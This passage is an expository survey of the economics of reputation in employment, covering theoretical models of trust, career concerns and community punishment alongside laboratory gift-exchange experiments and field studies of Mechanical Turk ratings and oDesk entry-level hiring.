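A boss could also reward whichever worker does better. In a one-off job this can be the best scheme, since comparing two workers cancels out luck that affects them both. But over time, the workers may agree to both slack off so that neither falls behind. A joint bonus removes this incentive, because both lose money if they slack.

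If no court enforces the bonuses, the boss's honesty matters as well. Fahn and colleagues describe work by Kvaloy and Olsen, who found that comparing workers makes a boss's promise easier to keep. A single prize costs the same whoever wins it, so the boss saves nothing by lying about who did best. The joint bonus in the example costs $432 when both workers succeed and nothing otherwise, which tempts the boss to deny their success. A boss who offers joint bonuses therefore needs more to lose from breaking the promise.

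### What other employers learn about a worker

An employee who expects to change jobs may work well to impress future employers. Economists call this motive career concerns. In a model by Bengt Holmström, which Mailath and Samuelson outline, neither the worker nor the employers know how talented the worker is. Employers judge talent from results and pay accordingly, so the worker tries harder than their present pay would justify. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it when judging talent, so a worker who slacked would look less talented than they are.

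A worker's incentive to impress employers fades as they learn more about the worker's talent. Suppose talent varies between workers as much as luck varies from year to year. If the first year's results are better than expected, employers raise their estimate of the worker's talent by half the difference. In the tenth year, they raise it by only an eleventh of the difference. A newcomer therefore has more reason to impress than someone with a long record, unless talent can change over time and employers remain uncertain about it.

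Building a reputation can be harder with one boss than with many employers. Wolitzky compares a labour market that only pays workers what it expects them to produce with a boss who also thinks ahead. The boss may suspect that an employee is working hard only to get a promotion and will slack off afterwards, and hard work before the promotion cannot disprove this.

References often contain very little information. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) gives the example of a reference stating only that Joe worked somewhere for twelve years with no recorded blemishes. In the paper's model, everyone is equally honest but temptations vary in strength, and employers see only how many black marks, or recorded betrayals, a worker has. Surprisingly, workers with more black marks behave better in this model.

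Suppose employers reject anyone who has betrayed an employer twice. In each period, a worker gets 1 for behaving well, and betrayal brings an extra amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The worker has a 90 per cent chance of still being in the labour market next period. In the model's solution, a worker with no past betrayals betrays the employer about 38 per cent of the time. A worker with one past betrayal does so only about 7 per cent of the time, because another would end the worker's career.

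If workers differ in honesty, a black mark is also evidence of bad character. An employer who sees one on an applicant's record cannot tell from the mark alone whether the applicant is a greater risk or has become more careful.

### When a whole community responds

In some trades, an agent who cheats one employer loses the chance to work for any other. Levin mentions the economic historian Avner Greif's comparison of medieval Maghribi and Genoese merchants. Among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean, an agent who cheated one merchant could expect the others to refuse to hire him. Genoese merchants relied more on their own relationships with their agents.

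A community like the Maghribis discourages cheating by worsening the cheat's outside options. Better outside options can weaken cooperation, but less so if they are open only to people with a clean record.

According to Greif, merchants joined the boycott of even skilled agents because an agent whom everyone else refuses to hire is harder to keep honest. An agent with a clean record can expect other work when a job ends, and would lose that prospect by cheating. Once other merchants refuse to hire him, he no longer has that prospect to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to make honesty worthwhile. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to refuse him too.

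Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if its members cannot recognise each other or share information. Each person cooperates until someone defects against them, and then defects against everyone they meet. A single defection therefore spreads through the community, and eventually others defect against the person who started it.

This kind of punishment is slow to reach the cheater. Suppose 100 bosses and 100 day labourers form random pairs every morning, and one boss starts cheating on the first day. The chance that the boss will meet a labourer who has started to shirk is 1 per cent on the second day, about 8 per cent on the fifth and about 47 per cent on the eighth. In the meantime, the boss can exploit people who still expect fair treatment. If the labourers shared information, they could all shun the boss on the second day.

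When defection spreads, it also harms people who did nothing wrong, and a misunderstanding can start it as easily as a real betrayal. A victim may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the collapse, which would weaken the threat of spreading defection. Kandori's proof therefore required that players lose enough by cooperating with a defector. Ellison removed that requirement and showed how a community could return to cooperation after a breakdown.

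### Noise, fading reputations and changes of name

Recruits usually rely on what former workers say, in person or on a review site. Some of these reports are unfair, and some workers say nothing because they have signed non-disclosure agreements. Suppose a fair boss gets a good report 80 per cent of the time and an exploitative boss gets one 40 per cent of the time. With the payoffs in Mailath's example, a boss whom recruits know to be selfish can then average at most 1.5 per period, however patient the boss is. To give the boss a reason to be fair, recruits must sometimes respond to bad reports by doing the minimum, even when the reports are wrong.

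If recruits think the boss might be someone who always acts fairly, a very patient selfish boss can still average close to 2. Noisy information therefore does not prevent a boss from building a reputation. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that under fairly general conditions such a reputation eventually disappears.

Suppose recruits are 99 per cent sure that the boss always acts fairly, and believe that a selfish boss would exploit them. A bad report lowers their confidence only to about 97 per cent. A selfish boss with such a good reputation can therefore exploit someone occasionally, and recruits will put the bad report down to chance. As bad reports accumulate, recruits work out that the boss is selfish. The boss still does well overall, because the early periods count most, but later recruits lose the protection that the reputation gave earlier ones.

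A reputation can last longer if recruits think the boss might change. In a model described by Mailath and Samuelson, a new firm sometimes replaces the old one, so customers never become certain of the firm's quality and trust it less after every bad result. Good conduct can then continue indefinitely if it takes little enough effort. Similarly, if workers worry that a worse manager might take over, the present manager has a reason to keep behaving well to show that he or she has not been replaced.

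*Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that in some games a patient player can benefit from a good reputation however little of the past newcomers see. But in a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, summarised by Wolitzky, recruits see only a limited number of past periods, and the boss exploits someone once all of those periods look clean, then gradually regains trust. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a thesis, studies newcomers who sample the past at random and are less likely to see older events. If the chance of seeing older events falls quickly enough with age, the long-lived player always takes the short-term gain.

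A boss with a bad reputation may be able to escape it by changing the firm's name, without waiting for people to forget. In Kreps's model, if workers trusted any new name, nobody would pay for an old one. An owner could earn 2 by abusing workers and then start again under a new name, much like a boss whose replacement workers know nothing of the past. Workers therefore have reason to be wary of all new firms, which makes it harder for honest ones to get started.

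### When protecting a reputation makes conduct worse

An employee may harm an employer to look competent. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) gives the example of a drug company's scientist who hopes to seem innovative by recommending a costly trial that will probably fail. Suppose the trial costs $20 million and has a 10 per cent chance of earning $100 million. The company loses $10 million on average, but the scientist gets a 10 per cent chance to prove their talent and loses no money if the trial fails.

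In the model, only a talented scientist can succeed, and the scientist wants to stay employed as long as possible. The company may lose by employing even a talented scientist who runs every risky trial. Deb and colleagues prove that such a company will never hire the scientist if a scientist who has succeeded can expect at least some further employment. This can happen even when the company is almost certain the scientist is talented.

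The relationship can work if both sides expect it to end once the scientist has succeeded, because success then no longer brings more work. But the company has to part with the scientist just when it has learned they are talented. Deb and colleagues compare this to term limits, which can improve policy because even politicians who have proved themselves must leave office.

People may also avoid doing the right thing because it looks bad. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Ely and Välimäki that could apply to a doctor choosing between aspirin and a heart transplant. Patients cannot tell which they need, and they know that some doctors always choose the transplant. A good doctor who has recently had several patients who needed transplants may prescribe aspirin to the next one to avoid looking like a bad doctor. Patients who foresee this stay away. The good doctor then has to start protecting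 their reputation earlier, and eventually no patients come.

A boss can face a similar problem with dismissals. Recruits may hear that the boss fired someone but not why, so they can't tell whether the employee shirked or the boss wanted to avoid paying a bonus. If a fair boss keeps a shirker to avoid seeming dishonest, the other employees have less reason to fear dismissal and may start to shirk too.

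## Laboratory experiments with employers and workers

In a real workplace, it is hard to tell why an employee works well. In a laboratory, an experimenter can keep the job and the payoffs the same and change only whether the employer and worker will meet again, whether they can recognise each other, or what others find out about them. The subjects earn money according to their choices, so a worker who makes an effort gives up some of that money.

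*Reputation and Reciprocity* (Gächter and Falk, 2002) cites experiments with the plain prisoner's dilemma, by Andreoni and Miller and by Cooper and colleagues, in which repeated play with one partner left people better off. Cooperation still tended to decline as those games went on.

Experimenters mostly study employment with the gift-exchange game, which Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl introduced in 1993. An employer sets a wage, and the worker then chooses how much effort to give, knowing that more effort reduces their own earnings. The employer cannot take the wage back, so only the worker is tempted to cheat within a round.

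### Ten partners or one

Gächter and Falk recruited 116 students in Vienna, none of whom studied economics. The employer offered a wage between 20 and 120 points. A worker who accepted chose an effort level from 0.1 to 1, which cost between 0 and 18 points. The employer earned (120 − wage) × effort, and the worker earned wage − 20 − cost of effort.

A selfish worker who will not meet the employer again chooses an effort of 0.1 at any wage. An employer who expects this offers 21, the lowest wage that leaves the worker a gain, so the employer earns 9.9 and the worker earns 1. With a wage of 70 and full effort, the employer would earn 50 and the worker 32.

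Sixty of the students played ten rounds with a different partner each time. The other 56 stayed with one partner for all ten. Everyone knew which arrangement they were in and when it would end.

Even among the students who kept changing partners, effort averaged 0.41, about four times the level predicted for selfish workers. Employers earned an average of 19.4 points a round, and workers earned 35.3. Where partners stayed together, wages were about the same but effort was higher until the tenth round, when it fell sharply to roughly the level among strangers. One would expect this pattern if some workers had been protecting their future wages and others had a different reason to work.

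Workers with a lasting partner also responded more strongly to pay. A wage 10 points higher went with about 0.07 more effort among strangers and 0.11 more among lasting partners. An employer who paid 50 and got an effort of 0.35 would earn 24.5. Raising the wage to 60 would barely pay for itself in the one-shot game, where earnings would rise to about 25.1, but would be clearly worthwhile in the repeated game, where they would rise to about 27.7.

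Some of the students then played another ten rounds under the same rules. Average effort rose slightly in both arrangements, and in the repeated game it again held up until the last round. If the effort had come from confusion, experience should have reduced it.

Two details fit the theory of trigger strategies less well. Employers moved the wage in the same direction as the worker's last change in effort only 32.6 per cent of the time. This figure probably understates how responsive they were, since an employer who kept paying a good wage after a small rise in effort would count as unresponsive. Wages and effort also tended to rise during the repeated game, whereas a standard reputation model predicts that they hold steady or fall as fewer rounds remain. Gächter and Falk suggest that each side took slightly larger risks as the other proved reliable, which resembles the slow start that some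 theorists recommend for new relationships.

### Working well with nothing to gain

A worker who works hard in return for a good wage from an employer they won't meet again gains nothing by it. Economists call the motive for doing so reciprocity, meaning a willingness to reward kind treatment or punish unkind treatment at one's own expense. In a continuing job, reciprocity looks the same as working hard to protect next month's wage. Experimenters can tell the two motives apart in the last round, when workers have no future wage to protect.

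Gächter and Falk used this to sort the workers. Among the 30 who kept changing employers, 16 clearly gave more effort for higher wages, while six chose the minimum effort most of the time whatever they were paid. The other eight fitted neither description.

With a lasting employer, 25 of the 28 workers made a last-round choice that allowed Gächter and Falk to classify them:

| Response to wages over the ten rounds | Effort in the last round | Workers |
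|---|---|---|
| Clearly gave more effort for higher wages | Above the minimum | 12 |
| Clearly gave more effort for higher wages | Minimum | 5 |
| No clear response | Minimum | 6 |
| No clear response | Above the minimum | 2 |

Gächter and Falk call the five workers in the second row imitators, selfish people who behaved like reciprocators as long as it was useful. Imitators made up a fifth of the workers they could classify, and reciprocators about half. The share of reciprocators was much the same as among strangers, so repetition did not seem to displace the motive to reciprocate. The theory of reputation in games with a known end requires only a small chance that the other player is a genuine cooperator, and in this experiment genuine cooperators outnumbered imitators by more than two to one.

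The evidence that these five were pretending is not very strong, because some of them may have been reciprocators with stingy employers. A reciprocator who received a poor final offer would also have chosen the minimum effort. All five did so in at least three of the ten rounds, and since their effort closely followed their wages, they had probably been offered some low wages. They also earned the least, 23.9 points a round against 34.6 for the reciprocators.

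Other incentives can weaken reciprocity. Gächter and Falk describe a 2000 experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which employers could announce a wage deduction for any detected shirking. Workers who faced this threat almost stopped rewarding good wages with effort. A boss who adds an explicit fine to a friendly arrangement may therefore lose more in goodwill than the fine gains. The prospect of working together again did not weaken reciprocity in Vienna.

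### A market where people choose their partners

Unlike the pairs in Vienna, employers and workers in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) could leave each other. The 238 subjects, all students in Zurich, played for 15 periods in markets of seven employers and ten workers. An employer could hire at most one worker per period, so at least three workers went without a job each time and each received 5 points.

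Employers offered a wage and stated the effort they wanted, either publicly or to one worker. Effort ranged from 1 to 10 and reduced the worker's earnings by up to 18 points. Each unit was worth 10 points to the employer, so maximum effort created a joint gain of 82 points.

There were three versions. In one, workers could choose any effort, and everyone kept the same identification number throughout, so people could return to a partner they trusted. In another, the numbers changed every period, which made this impossible. In the third, the numbers were fixed and the computer enforced the effort that the employer had asked for. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, give the averages:

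| Seven employers, ten workers | Effort | Wage | Employer's earnings | Worker's earnings | Trades in relationships of six periods or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free effort, partners recognisable | 6.9 | 40.1 | 29 | 29 | 45% |
| Free effort, partners not recognisable | 3.3 | 24.3 | 9 | 21 | 0% |
| Enforced effort, partners recognisable | 9.3 | 33.3 | 60 | 17 | 4% |

Being able to recognise a partner doubled effort. Employers could not see how a worker had treated anyone else, so the increase came from each pair's own history, not from a public reputation.

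Most of the long relationships disappeared when the computer enforced effort, even though people could recognise each other just as easily, so convenience or habit explains few of them. People kept the same trading partner when they had to rely on trust, and otherwise cared little whom they traded with.

Workers earned more when nobody could enforce their effort. With enforcement, they competed for scarce jobs and earned 17 points per trade, while employers earned 60. Without it, an employer who wanted good work had to make the job worth keeping, as in efficiency wage theory. Each side then earned 29 points, and the total fell from 77 to 58.

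The threat worked because employers offered their current worker about 49 points, but only about 25 in public offers. A worker who shirked instead of giving full effort saved 18 points, but if the employer then dropped them, they lost a premium of about 24 points in the next period alone and might find no job at all. As the end approached, workers had fewer premiums left to lose, and effort fell.

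Later experiments used similar markets to separate the motives. *Social Preferences and Relational Contracting Performance* describes one in which subjects' simple choices about sharing money predicted how they behaved when they traded with each other over many periods. According to Brown and colleagues, Roe and Wu also measured people's preferences before such a market and classified only 28 per cent as unselfish, but found that the prospect of further dealings disciplined the selfish ones, employers as well as workers. In an earlier experiment, Wu and Roe allowed employers to break their promises about pay and found that lasting relationships gave them a reason to keep those promises.

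### When workers are scarce

A worker who can easily find another job has less to lose by shirking. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters by reversing the numbers, so that ten employers competed for seven workers. Every worker who wanted a job could get one, and new employers could not see how a worker had behaved elsewhere. The rules were otherwise the same, and 255 new subjects took part.

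| Ten employers, seven workers | Effort | Wage | Employer's earnings | Worker's earnings | Trades in relationships of six periods or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free effort, partners recognisable | 6.7 | 54.2 | 13 | 44 | 23% |
| Free effort, partners not recognisable | 4.9 | 41.6 | 8 | 35 | 0% |
| Enforced effort, partners recognisable | 9.6 | 72.6 | 23 | 56 | 2% |

Long relationships were about half as common as when jobs were scarce. Employers were just as willing to keep a good worker, and offered to renew the contract in about 80 per cent of cases where the worker had done what they asked. The difference came from workers, who accepted 72 per cent of the renewals they were offered, compared with 98 per cent when jobs were scarce. Most of those who refused took another job that paid at least as much. Of the 16 who moved to a lower wage, 14 had an employer who had cut their pay or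 failed to raise it.

Effort hardly changed, at 6.7 compared with 6.9. Brown and colleagues conclude that good work does not depend on the threat of unemployment. Judging by their figures, the threat of losing a particular employer also seems to have mattered less when workers were scarce. Making partners recognisable added only 1.8 to average effort then, compared with 3.6 when jobs were scarce, and the premium for staying was about 15 points instead of 24.

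Reciprocity seems to have made up the difference. Competition pushed wages up, and workers responded to good pay even from employers they could not recognise. At any given wage below 60, their effort among strangers was almost the same in both markets. A fair number of workers gave up a good deal of money in this way. In the versions without recognisable partners, a little over half of the workers left the employer at least 30 per cent of the joint gain on average when workers were scarce, and 40 per cent did so when jobs were scarce. (The paper's text gives 46 and 60 per cent, but its own table shows that these were the workers who left the employer less.)

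Employers had the most to gain from a lasting relationship in this market. In an earlier draft with the same title, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2005) broke down earnings by how long each relationship lasted. Employers earned almost nothing from workers they hired only once, about 28 points a period in relationships of two to ten periods, and 39 in longer ones. Workers earned between 42 and 45 points a period regardless of the relationship's length. Part of this pattern must come from selection, because employers drop workers who shirk, so relationships that start badly tend to be short.

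These comparisons rest on only four or five sessions of each version, and people in the same session influence one another. When workers were scarce, average effort ranged from 5.4 to 8.0 across the sessions with recognisable partners, and from 3.6 to 7.2 across those without. One group of strangers had higher average effort than three of the groups who could form relationships. The difference in effort is still unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in long relationships is less certain, because their frequency varied widely between sessions. Brown and colleagues also ran the two markets in different years.

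Reversing the numbers of employers and workers raised the average wage by 39 points when the computer enforced effort, but by only 14 when workers chose their effort freely and employers could recognise them. An employer who relies on a worker's goodwill has a reason to pay more than the lowest wage the market allows.

### When the employer can abuse authority

Employers in the gift-exchange game can pay a low wage, but they have no power over the worker after paying it. A real boss also decides what the employee has to do. In 1951 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that this authority is useful when conditions change, but that the boss can abuse it. *Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) studies this trade-off in an experiment.

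The three tasks cost the worker 0, 40 and 130 points. There were two equally likely states of the world. The 0-point task was the most efficient in one, and the 40-point task in the other. The 130-point task always brought the employer the most revenue, but only 30 points more than the efficient task. The employer could offer a contract that fixed the task in advance, or an employment contract that left the choice of task until the state was known.

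| Arrangement | Employer's average revenue | Worker's average cost | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed task | 140 | 40 | 100 |
| Employment, with the efficient task | 180 | 20 | 160 |
| Employment, with the 130-point task | 210 | 130 | 80 |

A fair employer with authority creates more value than a fixed contract, and an abusive employer creates less. When employers abuse their authority, they gain 30 points and workers lose an extra 110 on average.

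Employers promised in 98.2 per cent of their employment offers not to demand the 130-point task. When identification numbers changed every period, they demanded it about half the time anyway. Workers at first believed the promises and accepted most employment contracts. They soon found that they earned less than under fixed contracts and became reluctant, and the share of employment contracts fell to about 40 per cent.

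When numbers stayed the same, far fewer employers abused their authority, and more than 80 per cent of contracts were employment contracts. Employers could now lose future earnings by abusing their authority. Suppose an employer receives half of the extra 60 points that fair employment creates over the best fixed contract. If the worker then refuses employment after being abused, and the employer cannot find another worker who will accept it, the employer gains 30 points once and loses 30 in every later period. With the usual payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the one-time gain also equals the loss in each later period.

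Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt argue that authority works well only when some employers are fair-minded and all employers can build a reputation. To show that fairness matters, they cite another version of the experiment in which partners could not recognise each other and employers had to impose the 130-point task in 80 per cent of cases. Employment contracts almost disappeared in that version, so their use among strangers had depended on a sizeable share of employers being fair-minded. The result is less direct evidence that lasting relationships also need such employers, because there was no matching version in which partners could recognise each other.

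The workers could also refuse. Their reluctance pushed employers back to fixed contracts in the version with strangers, and their readiness to leave restrained employers in the other version. An employee who cannot afford to turn down a job has neither protection, and the experiment included no one in that position.

### Oxford and Accra

Nearly all of these subjects were students in Austria or Switzerland. In *When no bad deed goes punished*, Davies and Fafchamps (2021) ran the same gift-exchange experiment with 192 students in Oxford and 304 in Accra, Ghana. In the basic version, one employer and one worker stayed together for five periods and then changed partners for another game. Low, medium and high effort cost the worker 0, 2 and 6 points and earned the employer 5, 20 and 40.

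Average wages were similar, at 13 points in Oxford and 14 in Accra. An employer who pays 14 gains 26 if the worker's effort is high and loses 9 if it is low. Workers gave at least the requested effort 60 per cent of the time in Oxford and 41 per cent in Accra. Employers made on average 6.7 points a period in Oxford and nothing in Accra. Workers earned 12 to 13 points in both places.

The reason appears in what employers did after they had paid an above-average wage (strictly, one above the median):

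| Worker's effort | Accra: employer cut the wage | Accra: kept it about the same | Oxford: employer cut the wage | Oxford: kept it about the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 46% | 70% | 19% |
| High | 46% | 48% | 7% | 88% |

Employers in Accra cut wages about half the time after low effort, but almost as often after high effort, so a worker could not expect to do much better by working hard. In Oxford, a worker who put in high effort could be fairly sure of keeping a good wage.

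Davies and Fafchamps also asked employers to set the next period's wage for each possible level of effort before they knew which one the worker had chosen, which showed whether employers planned to punish low effort. Employers in Oxford planned on average to pay about 14 points more after high effort than after low. In Accra the average gap was about 8 points, only slightly more than the 6 points a worker saves by shirking. Only 18 per cent of employers in Accra set a wage to follow high effort, compared with 61 per cent in Oxford.

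Wage cuts did not improve later effort in Accra. Workers whose wages were cut after they shirked in an early game shirked more in the following games than other early shirkers did. In Oxford they shirked slightly less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Employers in Accra who did not bother to punish shirking may therefore have judged correctly how their workers would respond.

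In another version, three employers competed for three workers, which made little difference in either city. Davies and Fafchamps then showed every employer how much effort each worker had given to the others. Oxford employers offered about 4 points more to a worker who had done what another employer asked, and about 8 more to one who had done what they themselves had asked. Employers in Accra did not adjust their offers to this record, and the share of workers who complied rose from 43 to 50 per cent, which could be chance. Even in Oxford, it is unclear whether shared records improved effort. The same workers complied more often after the records appeared, but in the final game the rate was 76 per cent both with and without shared records.

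According to Davies and Fafchamps, the two groups brought different expectations to the game. If workers do not expect effort to raise their pay, and employers do not expect pay cuts to raise effort, neither has a reason to act differently. The theory of repeated games allows for this because such games can have many equilibria. Employers in Accra may have cut wages after high effort to see whether the worker would do the same for less, and kept paying shirkers hoping they would eventually respond. Davies and Fafchamps admit that they cannot fully explain why employers continued to do this while losing money.

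They considered several other explanations:

- **Misunderstanding.** The tablets displayed the payoffs of every choice, everyone had three practice rounds, and employers in Accra said afterwards that low effort had caused their losses. But 73 per cent of them ran out of time when asked to plan a wage to follow low effort, compared with 33 per cent in Oxford, so the planning stage may have been harder for them.
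- **Less reciprocity.** Workers in both cities gave more effort for higher wages. The response was weaker in Accra, but in the statistical model that Davies and Fafchamps fitted, the difference in people's concern for fairness was too small to account for the gap in effort.
- **Different kinds of students.** Age, gender, personality and having a parent in business did not account for the gap. Judging by these traits alone, the students in Accra should have punished shirking more than those in Oxford.

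A follow-up in Ghana with 559 students and 61 owners of small and medium-sized firms gave similar results, so the pattern in Accra was not confined to one set of sessions. In the employer role, students paid about 2 points more after high effort and business owners about 3.5 more, compared with about 10 in Oxford. This difference may not reflect anything about Ghana as a whole, because the comparison involves one city in each country and the Oxford sessions took place two to three years later. Still, the results show that people do not automatically use trigger strategies when they meet repeatedly. In a workplace, employees may need to see good work rewarded before they believe it will be.

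### Small sums and a known last round

Little money was at stake in these experiments. In the experiment on authority, an employer who demanded the 130-point task gained two Swiss francs. The students in Vienna earned about €11 for up to two hours, and those in Zurich about 60 francs for two hours. People may be more willing to return a kindness when it costs them pocket money than a month's rent. The sums were also too small to reproduce the fear of losing a livelihood, which gives many bosses their power.

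Effort was a number that the worker chose and paid for, so it involved no fatigue, boredom or pride in the result. Employers learned exactly how much effort they had received as soon as the round ended, so they could not mistake bad luck for laziness. The experiments therefore do not show how well cooperation survives honest misunderstandings, which in theory are a large part of what makes it difficult to sustain.

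Subjects in every experiment also knew which round would be the last. This helped to separate reciprocity from calculation, but most jobs have no known end date, so the late drop in effort is best compared with the final weeks of a temporary contract. In the more recent Zurich experiment on trust and contract enforcement, a longer game postponed the drop, so good work might continue for much longer in an open-ended job. But none of these experiments varied the chance that a relationship would continue, so they do not test how high that chance must be for cooperation to be worthwhile.

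## Field experiments on pay and employer reputation

In field experiments, researchers have hired people to do real work, such as typing, making phone calls, stuffing envelopes and knocking on doors, often without telling them they were in an experiment. Researchers have most often tested whether workers reciprocate generous or stingy pay when they have nothing to gain by it. Fewer studies examine reputation, and one of these found a market in which employers can cheat almost whenever they want.

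### Keeping the work and refusing to pay

Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online market where employers post short tasks, such as transcribing audio or labelling pictures. The worker does the task first. The employer can then reject the work for any reason or none, and keep it without paying. The worker cannot appeal, and the rejection lowers an approval score that other employers use to screen applicants. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, chose this market because neither Amazon nor the government restrained employers from taking work without paying.

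The employer moves last and may never deal with the worker again, so this is close to a one-shot, one-sided dilemma. If every employer took the short-term gain, nobody would work there, yet Amazon reported more than 500,000 registered workers in 2010. Workers on such sites can seldom be choosy. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) cites an estimate that 160 million people are registered on online labour platforms worldwide, and notes that registered workers always far outnumber the jobs.

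Amazon offered no way to rate employers, so workers used Turkopticon, a browser add-on that volunteers run. It shows scores from 1 to 5 for how fairly, generously and promptly an employer pays and how well it communicates. By November 2013, fewer than 9,000 people had written a total of 105,909 reviews of 23,031 employers. Writing a review takes time, and praising a good employer attracts rivals for a limited supply of tasks, so a selfish worker would read the reviews and write none.

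Benson and colleagues worked out when such a site could keep an employer honest. Let *y* be what a task is worth to the employer, *w* the promised pay, and *k* the share of workers who know the employer's record, either from the site or from their own experience. In their model, workers who cannot check an employer's record turn the job down. The employer then does better to keep paying if:

k(y − w)/(1 − δ) ≥ y

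Suppose a task is worth 40 cents, the pay is 20 cents and δ is 0.9. The employer does better by paying if at least one worker in five knows its record. In a survey of 100 workers, 55 mentioned Turkopticon when asked how they chose employers, so this condition looks easy to meet.

### Thirty-six invented employers

To measure the value of an employer's reputation, Benson and colleagues opened 36 employer accounts under common names such as Mark Kelly and Joseph Warren. They gave twelve accounts good reviews on Turkopticon, gave twelve bad reviews, and left twelve unrated. They copied the text from real reviews. Over three days, the accounts took turns posting the same task for an hour each. The task paid workers 20 cents to pick out the alcoholic drinks on a picture of a grocery receipt.

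Over the whole 72 hours, well-rated employers received work about twice as fast as badly rated ones. Benson and colleagues prefer an estimate of 84 per cent faster, with a margin of error from roughly 40 to 140 per cent. This estimate leaves out the last twelve hours because, on the third afternoon, a worker noticed the similar names and reviews and posted a list of the accounts on Reddit. Unrated employers received work 36 per cent faster than badly rated ones. Quality was about the same for all three groups, with 61 to 63 per cent of receipts free of errors.

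Every rating behind these bad reputations was the lowest possible, and only 1.1 per cent of real employers with a similar number of reviews scored as poorly. An ordinary bad reputation probably has a smaller effect. The effect would be larger if more workers used the site, since only those who saw the ratings could react to them.

### Whether slower work deters non-payment

The badly rated employers still got more than half as much work as the well-rated ones, whereas in the model they would have got none. Many workers who could not check an employer's record evidently took the job anyway. This makes cheating much more attractive than it is in the model.

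Suppose one employer has a good rating and pays everyone 20 cents a task. Another has a bad rating and pays nobody. A third also pays nobody but keeps opening new accounts and so never has a rating. At the speeds in the experiment, their profits over the same period would be:

| Employer | Tasks completed | Profit if a task is worth 40 cents | Profit if it is worth 60 cents | Profit if it is worth $1 |
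|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well rated, pays everyone | 184 | $37 | $74 | $147 |
| Badly rated, pays nobody | 100 | $40 | $60 | $100 |
| Always unrated, pays nobody | 136 | $54 | $82 | $136 |

Honesty is more profitable than open cheating only if a task is worth more than about 44 cents to the employer, or more than twice the pay. For honesty to be more profitable than cheating under new names, the task has to be worth nearly 80 cents. Being patient doesn't make honesty the more profitable choice, because the cheat's higher profit continues month after month.

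The table's figures also hold only if the employer always has more tasks to post. An employer with a single batch to finish loses only time from a bad rating. If a well-rated employer could get 1,000 receipts read in ten hours, a badly rated one would wait a little over eighteen hours and could save the whole $200 by rejecting all the work. A higher offer would shorten the wait. Benson and colleagues estimate that a badly rated employer would have to promise 59 cents to attract work as fast as a well-rated one promising 20 cents, but the higher offer costs nothing if the employer plans to reject everything.

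So the gain in speed is large enough to deter some employers from not paying, mainly those who need a lot of work quickly and value it at well over what they pay, but it is too small to explain why most employers paid.

### An audit of real employers

Most employers paid, including those with poor ratings. In a second experiment, one research assistant picked real tasks by the employer's rating and passed them to another, who did not know the ratings and tried to do every task well. They completed about 600 tasks. Well-rated employers rejected just over 1 per cent of the work, unrated employers about 4 per cent and badly rated employers about 7 per cent.

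The difference in hourly earnings was larger. The assistant earned $2.83 an hour from well-rated employers and just under $2.00 from the others, so a worker who used the ratings could earn about 40 per cent more. Only a fifth of this gap came from unpaid work. The rest arose because the other employers' tasks took longer relative to what they paid. Well-rated and badly rated employers advertised almost the same pay per task, about 28 cents, and a worker could not easily tell before starting a task how long it would take.

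The audit confirms that the ratings were informative, even though they came from anonymous volunteers. It does not establish that they made anyone behave better, because fair employers would earn good ratings even if they never looked at the site. Something other than the ratings, perhaps conscience, must have restrained the badly rated employers, who paid for about 93 per cent of tasks when they could have paid for none. *The Timing of Discretionary Bonuses* (Boosey and Goerg, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers who decided on a bonus after all the work was done paid it only 18 per cent of the time. But those managers had not promised a bonus, and withholding promised money may feel more like theft.

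### When the rating site went down

Turkopticon's servers failed seven times in about a year, for ten and a half hours on average. Benson and colleagues compared how quickly workers took up tasks during these failures and in the weeks around them. Badly rated employers were hardly affected, presumably because workers who used the site already avoided them. During the failures, workers took up tasks more slowly from well-rated employers who seldom posted, and more quickly from well-rated employers whom most workers already knew.

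A rating site therefore matters most to small and new employers, who have no other way to show that they pay. It also partly solves the problem that nobody is willing to work for an honest newcomer, provided that a few workers take the first risk and report back. But the site's outages were too short to show whether employers would start cheating without it, which would take months to see. The data also covered only promised pay, not actual pay.

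A bad rating would matter more if the employer could not escape it. At the time of the study, an employer only had to fill in some forms and wait for approval to get a new account. Reviewers on Turkopticon warned each other about employers who had changed their names. Amazon has since made this harder by requiring a tax number.

### A worker's first rating

Workers need a record too, and they may struggle to get the first job that would give them one. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested this on oDesk, an online market where employers had to rate workers publicly after each job. Pallais invited data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job, and 3,767 applied asking for $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 of these applicants at random, rated their work from 1 to 5, and tracked the whole group's later employment on the site.

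Getting the job roughly tripled the earnings of inexperienced workers over the next two months. The timing suggests that the rating caused the increase. The workers' prospects did not improve while other employers could see only that they had been hired, but improved as soon as the ratings appeared. If the workers had benefited mainly from practice or from being chosen, the ratings should have mattered less.

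For half of those hired, Pallais also planned a detailed comment on speed, accuracy and punctuality, though the university's ethics rules allowed this only for workers who scored at least 4. The comments raised earnings on average, helping workers who had done well and hurting those who had done poorly. Ordinary references on oDesk contained much less information. Most employers wrote a sentence or two of general praise, and 83 per cent of low-wage data-entry workers averaged 4 or better.

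An employer who tries out a newcomer has to supervise them and risks getting bad work, while every other employer can see the result for free. Pallais argues that employers therefore hire too few newcomers. Total employment rose in the kinds of work the experiment affected most, compared with the rest of the site, which suggests that the hired workers did not just take jobs from others like them.

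A threefold rise in earnings gives a newcomer a strong reason to do a first job well, even for an employer they will never work for again. Pallais did not test how strongly workers respond to that incentive, because everyone hired knew they would be rated.

### Raises that buy a morning's work

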